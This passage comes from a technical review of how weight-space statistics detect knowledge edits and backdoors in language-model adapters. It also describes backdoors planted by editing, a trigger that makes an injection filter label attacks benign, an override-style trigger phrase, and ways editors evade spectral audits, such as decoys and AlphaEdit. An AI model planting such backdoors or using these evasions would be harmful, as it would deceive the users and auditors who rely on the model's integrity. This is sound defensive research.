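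A simpler statistic, the average cosine between two rows of the weight matrix, separates edited from unedited GPT models more sharply. Each row of a rank-one update is a multiple of the same vector, and in GPT2-XL and GPT-J more than 80% of the rows point the same way along it. Adding the update therefore makes the rows of the whole matrix more alike. In GPT2-XL, the average cosine is 0.00009 before editing and between 0.006 and 0.018 afterwards, depending on the relation. In Llama 3, about half the update's rows point each way, so their effects cancel and the average cosine does not increase significantly. A detector tuned to this statistic on the GPT models would therefore miss edits in Llama 3, even though those edits are also rank-one.

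Other detectors examine a model's behaviour instead of its spectrum. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) trained a small classifier on outputs and internal representations. The classifier recognised ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT2-XL with high accuracy, but it had to be trained for each editing method and did not generalise well to unfamiliar ones.

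### Recovering what the editor wrote

The edited matrix can also reveal the planted answer. Youssef and colleagues built EditScope, which uses the rest of the model to decode the matrix. They feed the model the same five new tokens each time, insert one edited matrix after another, and train the other weights of a single layer until the model outputs the answer planted by each edit.

The training data contained 600 edited matrices from 20 relations. The test data contained 300 further edits from the same relations and 330 edits from 11 relations not used in training. The table gives the percentage of planted answers recovered, averaged over five runs.

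| Model | ROME, same relations | ROME, new relations | r-ROME, same relations | r-ROME, new relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 | 96.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

The decoder may have seen some of the harder test's answers in training, even though the relations are new, because CounterFact reuses answers across relations. For example, "Sweden" is both a false location for a university and a false country of origin for a film. The relation itself is harder to recover. A simple classifier choosing among 30 relations was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL, 57% for GPT-J and 27% for Llama 3, against about 4% for the baseline.

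Youssef and colleagues attribute EditScope's accuracy mainly to overfitting, since ROME makes the planted answer far more probable than an ordinary fact. Making the training set also requires editing the original model hundreds of times, and anyone able to do that could instead subtract the original matrix from the edited one.

In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker can learn more by subtracting the weights of the original model from those of a model edited to erase private information. The rank of the difference, ΔW, gives the number of edited facts. After multiplication by C, as for a single ROME edit, the input directions of ΔW span the keys of the edited subjects. They then run a list of candidate names through the original model and pick those whose activity lies mostly within that span. On Llama 3, they identified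 over 99% of the edited subjects.

The attack works only if the candidate list contains the right name, which is much easier to ensure for people or places than for an arbitrary trigger phrase. Sun and colleagues show that an editor can also defend against it by writing decoys into the update, which mislead the search while the edit keeps working.

### Many edits and less conspicuous editors

Bottom-rank approximation is harder to use with editing methods other than ROME. MEMIT spreads one edit over several matrices, so Youssef and colleagues dropped components from all of them at once. Dropping one component from each matrix reversed only 7% of edits in Qwen2.5 and 3% in Mistral-7B. The best results were 55% in Qwen2.5, with 33 components dropped, and 75% in Mistral-7B, with 54 dropped.

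AlphaEdit's edits are harder to find without the original weights. It restricts the update to input directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. For a single fact, its formula still gives a rank-one change to each matrix, so an auditor with the original weights would find it as easily as a ROME edit. Without those weights, the best reversal rate in GPT2-XL was 81% and required dropping 475 of the matrix's 1,600 components. In Llama 3, it was 64% and required dropping 2,162 of 4,096. Such a matrix has no dominant singular value to find. EditScope also fails, recovering fewer than 3% of the planted answers.

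MEND, which trains a separate network to predict weight changes, shows the opposite pattern. Dropping one component reversed 74% of its edits in GPT2-XL, but dropping three reversed only 20%. An auditor who doesn't know which editor the attacker used therefore cannot safely choose k, the number of components to drop.

When MEMIT edited 1,000 facts at once, the best reversal rates were 59% in GPT-J, 67% in Mistral-7B and 47% in Qwen2.5, reached by dropping between 105 and 1,065 components. AlphaEdit's rates were almost the same as with a single edit.

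Edits may have more in common than their spectra show. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single on–off mask over the edited weights. It reversed 80% of the ROME and MEMIT edits used to train it and over 70% of new ones, which suggests that edits to different facts rely on a shared mechanism. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and recovered 80% of held-out edited facts with a learned addition to the prompt. That addition also improved factual recall in unedited models by a relative 54%, so a changed answer under their method is not by itself a sign of editing.

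### Backdoors planted by editing

An edited fact resembles a backdoor whose trigger is a subject's name. But a name has a fairly stable meaning, while a trigger has to work in the middle of any text, where the surrounding words change the activity it produces. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that model editing can still plant a working backdoor. The method needed only 15 examples and about two minutes, and the paper reported attack success rates of up to 100% with little effect on ordinary inputs. The backdoors also survived further fine-tuning.

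Because the trigger's activity varies, BadEdit uses several keys for one backdoor and changes several layers. It also edits in normal answers for clean versions of the same examples. With 15 examples of each kind, the update to each matrix can have a rank of up to 30, so it is no longer guaranteed to be rank one. A dominant singular value is still likely if the examples share a payload. By the formula for similar edits in the theory above, 15 keys with pairwise cosines of only 0.1 give a singular-value ratio of 19 if their required output changes have pairwise cosines of 0.9. The clean examples could lower this ratio.

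No one seems to have published a test of a singular-value detector on BadEdit. The nearest evidence is in Tanveer's *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), where a spectral check flagged one of the two matrices altered to plant a backdoor in Phi-2. However, harmless adaptation can produce similar signs. BadEdit may also be less of a threat to newer models. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) repeated the attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models and found much lower success rates than on GPT-2.

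Bottom-rank approximation is also harder to apply to a backdoor than to a fact. An auditor who suspects that a particular fact was edited can ask the model about it before and after dropping components. An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't directly check whether the payload is gone, and has to rely on indirect signs such as the number of different continuations the model produces.

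### Corrections and lies

ROME uses the same formula for any fact, so even a perfect detector of rank-one edits could not distinguish a correct update, such as changing Germany's chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz, from a false one, such as moving the Hellenic Army to Glasgow. The size of the edit depends on how far the new output is from the old one, not on whether the new answer is true. Experiments on CounterFact cannot show whether true and false edits differ, since all its edits are false.

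To tell the two apart, an auditor has to examine the content of the edit. EditScope might return "Merz" or "Glasgow", but the auditor still has to know which is right. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing language models, describes classifiers that distinguish factual updates from misinformation, bias and offensive content. Youssef and colleagues object that such classifiers need a list of possibly edited facts, which an auditor rarely has.

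The same problem affects the repair. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits to a model and tried to reverse 50 while keeping the other 50. When they deleted the top components of a ROME-edited Llama 3 outright, only 31% of the edits they wanted to keep still gave the edited model's answer. Learning to shrink individual entries within the top singular vectors instead raised this to 84%. For the edits they wanted to undo, agreement with the original model rose from 28% to 76%, close to the 79% from outright deletion. So several edits can share the same dominant components and still be partly separable. The method requires the auditor to supply the list of facts to reverse.

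## Detectors trained on labelled clean and backdoored models

No formula predicts the singular values of an ordinary fine-tune, so researchers train many adapters with and without backdoors, compute statistics of each weight update, and fit a classifier to separate the two groups. They then test the classifier on adapters that weren't used to fit it. A good score shows that the groups differ, but the backdoor may not be the cause if anything else varied between them.

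### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built such collections for three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to fit the detector and set its threshold, and another 50 of each to test it. The adapters have rank 16 and target layer 21. The detector computes five statistics for the update to each of that layer's four attention matrices (query, key, value and output): σ₁, the Frobenius norm, concentration, spectral entropy and the kurtosis of the entries. A classifier combines these twenty numbers into one score. The detector labelled every test adapter correctly on all three base models.

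The dominant singular value, σ₁, did little by itself to separate backdoored models from clean ones, with an AUC of only 0.62 to 0.65. Concentration had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83, and kurtosis, which this detector computes over the entries of ΔW, reached 0.98.

Even these figures overstate detection performance, because they come from the calibration adapters and don't account for direction. A high AUC can mean that backdoored adapters have either larger or smaller values than clean ones. The direction can flip between base models, so a rule that scores 0.8 on one model would score 0.2 on another where the same difference is reversed.

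Weak statistics can make a strong detector when combined. Suppose two clean updates have σ₁ of 2 and 4 and Frobenius norms of 4 and 8, while two backdoored updates have σ₁ of 3 and 6 and the same norms. The AUC is 0.75 for σ₁ and 0.5 for the norm, which is no better than chance. But σ₁ minus 0.625 times the norm is negative for both clean updates and positive for both backdoored ones, because it corrects σ₁ for the overall size of the update.

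A flexible combination can also pick up differences unrelated to backdoors. The clean adapters were trained on eight public datasets, including general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues don't specify which clean data they mixed with the poisoned examples. If the clean data for all the backdoored adapters came from one of these datasets, or from a ninth, the classifier could reach 100% by recognising the dataset. The study has no matched controls to exclude this possibility.

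The paper's first version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, covered only Llama-3.2-3B and reported 97% accuracy with "less than 2%" false positives. Its classifier correctly labelled 49 of 50 clean test adapters and 48 of 50 backdoored ones, so the false-positive rate was exactly 2%. That version summed the four attention updates before decomposing the result, so a change that appears in two matrices with opposite signs can cancel out. The classifier gave most weight to kurtosis (0.45) and concentration (0.35), and little to σ₁ (0.06) or entropy (0.04).

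The first version also gives a worked example of one backdoored adapter, with a σ₁ of 8.5, a concentration of 0.92 and a Frobenius norm of 12.3. These numbers cannot all be right, because the first two imply that the singular values sum to about 9.2, and a Frobenius norm cannot exceed that sum. The example shows how to calculate the score, but its values are not reliable as references.

The two versions also differ on the role of rank. The first argued that rank 8 leaves too weak a backdoor signal and that rank 32 lets the backdoor blend into the rest of the update. In the current version, a separability score at layer 21 is 0.61 at rank 8, 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32. The score varies more by layer. At rank 16, it is 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.74 at layer 27. The score is the average of four measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the settings tested. Three of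 the measures come from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. The score is useful for choosing a layer, but a value of 0.07 doesn't mean that a weight-based detector would fail at that layer.

A separate analysis of 2,104 adapters shows why each base model needs its own calibration. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues averaged the five statistics over all the matrices in each adapter and compared adapters by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.32 for pairs built on the same base model and −0.15 for pairs built on different ones. Backdoors shifted the statistics consistently within each model family, but the family made a larger difference than the backdoor.

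### Payload words in the top direction

Separating two groups of adapters doesn't show that the dominant singular direction is related to the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked for a connection in the output matrix of layer 21 in Llama-3.2-3B, where the backdoor's payload is a word of the "HACK" family. They projected the dominant singular direction onto the model's vocabulary, which gives every token a score, and listed the 20 tokens with the highest positive scores. They then recorded the position of the first payload token in the list, or 21 if there was none.

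| Adapters | Average position of the first payload token |
|---|---|
| Clean | 21.0 |
| Backdoored, 1% of examples poisoned | 20.35 |
| Backdoored, 3% poisoned | 9.59 |
| Backdoored, 5% poisoned | 4.75 |

An average of 21.0 means the payload never appeared in any clean adapter's list. At 5% poisoning, the payload was usually near the top of the list, which is good evidence that the leading direction writes towards it. At 1%, it was almost always missing.

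The choice of positive scores matters because a singular vector's sign is arbitrary. If the decomposition returns the vector with its sign flipped, the payload moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom, so an auditor should read both ends. The auditor also has to recognise the payload, which is easy when it is a word like "HACKED". A backdoor that makes a model agree with the user, or choose one news category over another, might leave only ordinary words in the list.

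### Update size as the signal

Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about singular values. His adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as INJECTION or BENIGN, where an injection is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. The trigger is "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. Lelle copied some of the injection prompts, put the trigger in front, labelled the copies BENIGN, and added them to 546 clean training examples. With 25 copies, one adapter had an attack success rate of 1.00 and a clean accuracy of 0.96.

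Lelle compared 4 clean adapters with 30 trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Each adapter changes 196 matrices, covering attention and MLPs in all 28 layers. The spread of update sizes, measured as the standard deviation of the size-adjusted Frobenius norm across these matrices, worked best and separated the groups perfectly. Concentration measures had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64, and the differences between groups had no consistent direction. Lelle concluded that his data "decisively rejected" the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant singular direction.

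Spectral entropy in the MLP matrices had an AUC of 0.917, with lower values in the poisoned group, so poisoning did make the singular values less even. Entropy can fall without concentration rising if the values below σ₁ change. The spectra (4, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 4, 1, 1) both have a concentration of 0.4, but the second has an entropy of 1.19 instead of 1.33 and a σ₁/σ₂ ratio of 1 instead of 2. Lelle's results are evidence against one dominant value, but they are consistent with a few strengthened directions.

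The perfectly separated groups are also close together. The clean adapters' spreads ran from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, and the poisoned ones' from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴. The gap between the groups is about 1% of the spread itself and about a third of the range among only four clean adapters. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because if poisoning had no effect, the four clean adapters would all rank below the other thirty about once in 46,000 tries.

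It is less clear whether the statistic detects a backdoor. Lelle also trained single adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, too few for the attack to work. The attack's success rates were 0.00, 0.00 and 0.017, yet the adapters' spreads were 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all higher than any clean adapter's. The spread with 10 examples was also higher than the average for adapters with 15 or 20, whose backdoors sometimes fired. The statistic seems to respond to a few training examples that contradict the rest. Harmless labelling errors might produce the same increase, but Lelle didn't train any adapters on them.

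### What happened at 7 billion parameters

Lelle repeated the experiment on two other base models. A later claim that the AUC falls from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion is correct for the spread of update sizes.

| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B (4 clean, 30 poisoned) | Qwen 7B (4 clean, 19 poisoned) | Llama 1B (3 clean, 3 poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of update sizes | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
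| Average update size | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average update size, MLPs only | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Spectral entropy, MLPs only | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Spectral entropy, all matrices | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Participation ratio | 0.775 | 0.579 | 0.778 |

No single statistic that Lelle tried on the 7B model scored above 0.70. The main reason is the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Regardless of how many examples were poisoned, adapters trained from seed 1 had spreads of 5.73 to 6.00 (in units of 10⁻⁵), and those from seed 42 had spreads of 6.23 to 6.42. Poisoning raised the average by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters at 1.5B, but by only a quarter of that standard deviation at 7B.

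The 7B comparison includes some failed attacks, since three poisoned examples gave an average success rate of only 6%. These failures lower the AUC but can't explain the result, because with 15 poisoned examples the attack worked 96% of the time and the average spread was still 6.13, the same as in clean adapters. An auditor might recover the signal by training a clean adapter from the same seed on the same data, but nobody who downloads an adapter is able to do that.

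On Llama 1B, four statistics scored 1.000, including the average update size, but the spread that had worked on Qwen 1.5B did not. A test with three clean and three poisoned adapters is very small. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned adapters highest one time in twenty by chance, and Lelle tested many statistics.

Thresholds didn't transfer between ranks either. The best threshold for rank 16 flagged no adapters at rank 8, clean or poisoned, and every adapter at rank 32. This is unsurprising because update sizes depend on training settings. An auditor could keep a separate threshold for each rank, since the file that accompanies an adapter normally records its rank, but would need a new set of clean adapters for each.

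A test that runs the model did better. Lelle put about 20 candidate prefixes in front of injection prompts and measured how far the most effective one exceeded the average. Using the threshold he had set for 1.5B models, the test flagged all six poisoned adapters he tried at 7B and did not flag the clean one. But the prefixes included other RFC citations, which also set off the backdoor. When he used a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", and removed all similar prefixes from the list, the test no longer distinguished backdoored adapters from a clean one.

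### Why the two studies favour different statistics

Lelle's clean adapters are nearly identical because they share one task, one dataset and one set of training settings. Their spreads differ by less than 3%, so an increase of 1% is visible. The clean adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues learn tasks as different as mathematics and question answering, and the size of an update depends on the task. Shape statistics remove that variation in size, so it makes sense that they do better in a mixed collection and σ₁ does poorly.

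The studies also differ in where the backdoor can be stored. If an adapter changes only the attention matrices of one layer, the whole backdoor must be in four small updates. Lelle's adapters change 196 matrices, including those in the MLPs, so the backdoor can be spread across many more updates. To test where it was, he ran a backdoored adapter on triggered prompts while replacing some of its internal outputs with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the last of the three MLP matrices in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the outputs of the attention value matrix never brought it below 47%, whichever four adjacent layers he chose. The experiment used only one pair of adapters and did not test the other three attention matrices. Still, it suggests that a detector restricted to attention could miss much of a backdoor when the adapter also changes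 the MLPs.

The payload may also matter. No ordinary task in the collection requires the output "HACKED", so the model has to learn a new output direction for the backdoor, and its errors on the backdoored training examples start out large. Lelle's payload is BENIGN, one of the two labels that the clean task already produces. According to the theory of repeated outer products, a backdoor with this kind of payload needs a new input direction but can reuse an existing output direction, so it is less likely to produce a separate dominant component.

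These explanations could all be true, and no experiment has yet tested them separately. That would require computing both sets of statistics on the same adapters while changing the task, the adapted layers and the payload one at a time.

### The singular-value ratio on its own

None of these studies reports an AUC for σ₁/σ₂ alone. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested σ₁ and concentration. Z-PEFT, the detector from Pitzalis and colleagues, takes the eight largest singular values as separate inputs. Its classifier computes a weighted sum, so it can respond to the difference between σ₁ and σ₂ but not directly to their ratio.

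Lelle comes closest to testing σ₁/σ₂. In his discussion, he lists "top eigenvalue ratios" among the spectral statistics that performed poorly, but he doesn't define them. If they are ratios of the two largest eigenvalues of ΔWᵀΔW, they equal (σ₁/σ₂)² and rank individual matrices in the same order as σ₁/σ₂, though averages over 196 matrices could still rank adapters differently. He also tested the largest singular value divided by the mean. At a fixed rank r, this is r times the concentration, so the two carry the same information.

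In the closest evidence, therefore, concentration reached an AUC of about 0.8 on adapters with a conspicuous payload at a single layer, while detection was little better than guessing on adapters that change the whole model. Testing the ratio directly would take little extra computation, since each of these studies has already computed the necessary singular values.

### Attacks and settings absent from training

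An auditor seldom knows which attack to expect, so a detector's score on familiar attacks is an upper limit on how useful it will be. The largest public collection for testing this is PADBench, which Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *PEFTGuard*. It contains 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for several base models, with ranks from 8 to 2,048 and five varieties of LoRA. Most of the attacks use one of four triggers: a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence about watching a film, a particular sentence structure, or a biblical style of writing. The last two cannot be identified from any single word. Every attack poisons 5% of the training examples.

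PEFTGuard, the detector introduced with the collection, stacks the complete query and value updates from every layer and passes them to a neural network, without using any spectral statistics. For Llama-2-7B, the input is 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, or about a billion numbers per adapter. When the test adapters came from the same attack and setting as the training adapters, accuracy was between 98% and 100% across all the attacks, adapter types and base models tested. It also reached 100% with the query, key or value updates alone. The weights of these adapters therefore contain enough information to tell clean and backdoored adapters apart, but these results don't show whether the singular values alone do.

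Sun, Cong and colleagues train the clean and backdoored adapters on samples from the same datasets, which removes one weakness of the Puertolas Merenciano collection. But the clean training sets are samples of ordinary task data, not matched controls, so the detector could be responding to training on any unusual phrase rather than to a backdoor.

Z-PEFT keeps more detail than a handful of statistics but less than the full matrices. Attention layers divide their work among parallel units called heads. Pitzalis and colleagues decompose each head's part of the query update, its part of the value update, and the sum of the two, and record 16 spectral statistics for each of the three. For Llama-2-7B, this gives about 49,000 numbers per adapter. They then fit a logistic regression, a classifier that converts a weighted sum of its inputs to a probability.

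They trained Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard on one trigger type at a time and tested both on all four types, using adapters that sort news stories into categories. Each cell gives Z-PEFT's AUC, then PEFTGuard's.

| Trained on | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare word | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.999 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.670 | 0.917 / 0.845 | 0.882 / 0.718 |
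| Rare word | 0.903 / 0.851 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.776 / 0.828 | 0.894 / 0.795 |
| Sentence structure | 0.880 / 0.892 | 0.601 / 0.722 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.959 / 0.849 |
| Biblical style | 0.952 / 0.965 | 0.872 / 0.662 | 0.996 / 0.986 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Both detectors are almost perfect when tested on the trigger type they were trained on. On other trigger types, the average score falls to 0.87 for Z-PEFT and 0.82 for PEFTGuard. Z-PEFT's worst result, 0.601, came from training on sentence-structure triggers and testing on rare-word triggers.

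Z-PEFT's average AUC rose to 0.94 when it was trained on three trigger types and tested on the fourth. PEFTGuard averaged 0.84, but it might have done better with more training time. Pitzalis and colleagues limited its training to 24 hours, enough for almost three passes through the data, while Z-PEFT needed about half an hour.

In these tests, an "unseen attack" has a new trigger but not a new payload, because all four news attacks make the model label the story "World". A detector that had learned to recognise a push towards that label would transfer from one trigger to another and still fail on a backdoor with a different payload. Checking for this would require holding out the payload as well as the trigger, which isn't possible with the news adapters.

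Pitzalis and colleagues also retested the first version of the Puertolas Merenciano detector. Its average AUC was 0.48 on unfamiliar triggers. On familiar ones, it scored 0.45 for rare words, 0.41 for sentence structure and 0.64 for biblical style. The test was hard for this detector because it reads only layer 21, which was chosen using a different base model, and PADBench supplies only two of the four attention matrices it was designed to use. The result also doesn't show how the current version, which keeps the matrices separate, would perform. Still, the large drop from 97% on one collection to about chance on another supports the suspicion that the original success depended on details of how the adapters were made.

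Z-PEFT had uneven results when trained on a wider mix of adapters. Pitzalis and colleagues combined four sources of data, six attacks, five adapter types and a wide range of ranks. On unseen adapters from these same configurations, the AUC was 0.9986. The AUC dropped to 0.635 on a held-out attack that uses the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" to trigger toxic text, even though the training set included another attack that produces toxic text.

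Changing the rank lowered detection scores less. When the training set contained only one attack at various ranks, Z-PEFT scored at least 0.98 on held-out ranks up to 1,024, and 0.96 on rank 2,048. A broader training set can make a detector worse on a particular case. On held-out rank 256, Z-PEFT scored 0.9999 when trained on the single attack and 0.887 when trained on the full mixture.

The clearest failure involved AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank of each update during training according to the importance of its singular values. Z-PEFT had an AUC of at least 0.99 on each of the other adapter types when it had not trained on that type, but only 0.26 on AdaLoRA. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. When training included AdaLoRA, the AUC was 1.00. The spectra of clean and backdoored AdaLoRA adapters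 therefore did differ, but not in the same direction as for the other types. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the direction of some statistics similarly changed between base models.

Z-PEFT's classifier is simple enough to show which inputs drove its decisions. Measures of concentration, kurtosis, entropy and rank contributed most, and their importance changed with the attack. Concentration and kurtosis mattered most for rare-word triggers, while stable rank was particularly important for AdaLoRA. No single layer, head or matrix consistently dominated. Pitzalis and colleagues infer that there is no universal signal and that the detector combines several properties. This is consistent with the weak scores of σ₁ and concentration elsewhere.

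### Whole models

Earlier detectors had to work with complete networks, mostly image classifiers. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) examined only the final layer, where each class has its own row of weights. In backdoored networks, the weights of the attacker's target class often had a visibly different distribution from those of the other classes. The method needs no data and almost no computation. It suits a backdoor that forces one class, but has no direct equivalent for a language model, whose payload can be any text.

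Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, trained a linear classifier on the weights of many labelled networks and found that it worked well on a range of detection benchmarks. To prepare the weights, they standardised them, selected the useful ones and, where possible, subtracted the weights of a reference model. They also aligned the networks, because reordering a layer's hidden units doesn't affect what the network computes, so two networks with identical behaviour may store the same weight in different positions. Singular values avoid this problem, since reordering a matrix's rows or columns leaves them unchanged.

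The TrojAI programme supplied labelled collections of models for work on these detectors, and its final report (2026) includes largest singular values among possible features. A classifier on raw weights becomes harder to train as models grow, because it needs one coefficient per weight (seven billion for a 7B model) and a research group can train only a limited number of such models as examples. Selecting features or subtracting reference weights reduces the difficulty. Fine-tuned language models usually have a public base model that can serve as the reference, but image classifiers trained from scratch have no common starting point to subtract.

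### From test scores to false alarms

A detector with no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a false-positive rate as high as 5.8%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 50 is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.058. The three detectors of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms among 150 clean adapters in total, which would lower the bound to 2.0% if all three had the same rate. For the first version, which had one false alarm in 50, the bound is 9.1%. For Lelle's detector, which had none on four clean adapters, it is 53%.

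Even a false positive rate of 2% produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector with that rate catches every backdoored adapter, and a repository holds 1,000 adapters, one of them backdoored. The detector flags that one and about 20 of the 999 clean adapters, so about one in 21 flagged adapters is backdoored. In a test set where half the adapters are backdoored, about 98% of the adapters it flags would be backdoored.

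| False-positive rate | Clean adapters flagged in 1,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 58 | 1 in 59 |
| 2% | 20 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 2 |

This result depends on the assumption that one adapter in 1,000 is backdoored. If one in ten were, 85% of the flags at a 2% false-positive rate would be correct.

An AUC gives even less idea of the workload. Z-PEFT's average AUC on unfamiliar triggers is 0.94. If clean and backdoored scores both follow bell curves of the same width, catching 90% of backdoors at that AUC requires flagging about 18% of clean adapters. In the repository above, about one flagged adapter in 200 would be backdoored. The accuracies that Pitzalis and colleagues report don't help estimate the workload, because the researchers set the threshold using the known number of backdoored adapters in the test set, as they acknowledge.

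Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.1% would require testing it on about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. Those adapters would also have to resemble the ones people share. In the first version's test, the 50 clean adapters came from four datasets that were also used for calibration, so the bounds apply to further adapters of that kind. A repository also contains adapters for poetry, medical notes and role-play that different people trained with their own settings, and none of these tests measured how often a detector would flag them.

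## Which singular directions carry the backdoor

To find which part of an update produces the payload, researchers change the update and run the model on triggered inputs. Subtracting the update's first k singular components, ΔWₖ, from the backdoored matrix tests whether the backdoor needs them. Adding only ΔWₖ to the original matrix tests whether those components are enough to produce the backdoor. Youssef and colleagues deleted leading components of the merged weights to undo edits, whereas most experiments on fine-tuned backdoors start from the update itself.

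### A spread-out update with a concentrated backdoor

*ProjLens* (2026) applies both operations to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images. Its projector, two matrices with a non-linear step between them, turns the output of a vision network into vectors that the language model takes as input. The researchers fine-tuned only the projector, with about one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, and planted four backdoors. Noise over the whole image made the model refuse to answer, a green patch made it append a fixed phrase to its caption, a prohibition sign made it describe a flying pink elephant, and an oil-painting style made it comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak). Attack success rates ranged from 82% to 98%.

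In the second matrix, the update's largest singular value was about 2.1 for the jailbreak and below 1.7 for the other three. The top component held just under half of the variance for the jailbreak and about 20% for the others. *ProjLens* overstates its case when it concludes that the updates have no dominant singular value and calls their energy diffuse. The matrix has 4,096 singular values, and in pure noise of that size the largest would hold only about 0.1% of the variance. A share of 20% corresponds to a stable rank of 5. The value of 2.1 means little by itself because the study has no projector trained on clean data for comparison.

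The researchers then subtracted the leading components from one matrix at a time. The table shows the resulting scores. These are evidently for triggered images, since the refusal model answered only 6% correctly with nothing removed. The last column shows the backdoored model's score on clean images. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones.

| Backdoor and score | Matrix | None removed | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 5 | Clean images |
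|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (% correct) | First | 6.0 | 20.8 | 70.5 | 61.7 | 66.7 |
| | Second | 6.0 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 61.7 | 66.7 |
| Added phrase (CIDEr) | First | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| | Second | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| False caption (CIDEr) | First | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| | Second | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Jailbreak (% harmless) | First | 28.9 | 86.9 | 81.1 | 76.0 | 99.2 |
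| | Second | 29.9 | 37.9 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 99.2 |

Removing one component nearly repaired the refusal backdoor (in the second matrix) and largely repaired the jailbreak (in the first). The false caption improved only partly, and the added phrase barely changed. CIDEr is a poor test here, though, because deleting components also deletes what the model learned about captioning, and the model scored only 0.24 on that dataset before fine-tuning. The refusal percentages are all multiples of 1/183, which suggests a test set of 183 questions, so the gap between 65.6% and 70.5% is nine answers.

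The researchers got a different result when they did the opposite, starting with the original projector and adding the first k components of both updates from the refusal backdoor. The attack success rate was 0.0% with k = 1 and 75.4% with k = 3. The best reconstruction reached 89.1%, close to the full backdoor's 91.8%.

According to the formulas in the appendix of *ProjLens*, ΔWₖ consists of the top k components of the whole update, the same one whose spectrum looked diffuse. The paper attributes the low-rank structure to the "backdoor-critical parameters", but it did not select a subset of weights before decomposing the update.

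### How both results can hold

Fine-tuning changes the weights in many directions that have little effect on any particular behaviour. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 update has leading singular values of 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0, and the other 4,093 are all about 0.044. The top component then holds 20% of the squared energy and the top three hold 39%, which leaves 61% in the tail. But an input of length 10 along the first right singular vector, v₁, produces an output of length 16, while an input of the same length spread over the tail directions produces one of length 0.44. If triggered images produce activity along the first three directions, a rank-three approximation discards the tail and keeps nearly all of the backdoor.

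Removing one component and adding one give different results because a payload appears only once the push towards it passes some threshold. Suppose three components contribute 5, 3 and 2 units and the threshold is 7. Together they give 10, which is enough. Deleting the first leaves 5, and adding the first alone also gives 5, so the payload appears in neither case. The top component is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and someone who ran only the deletion experiment could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was rank-one.

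*ProjLens* found a dominant singular value in the model's activity rather than in its weights. For each image, the researchers subtracted the original projector's output from the backdoored one's and decomposed the difference, with one row per image patch. Some singular values exceeded 800, and the leading output direction hardly varied from image to image. For the refusal backdoor, tokens such as "I" and "m", as in "I'm sorry", were often among the closest to that direction. The singular values of a weight matrix reflect all input directions equally, but the inputs that reach the matrix usually share a large component. An update with no dominant singular value can therefore still move all of those inputs in the same direction.

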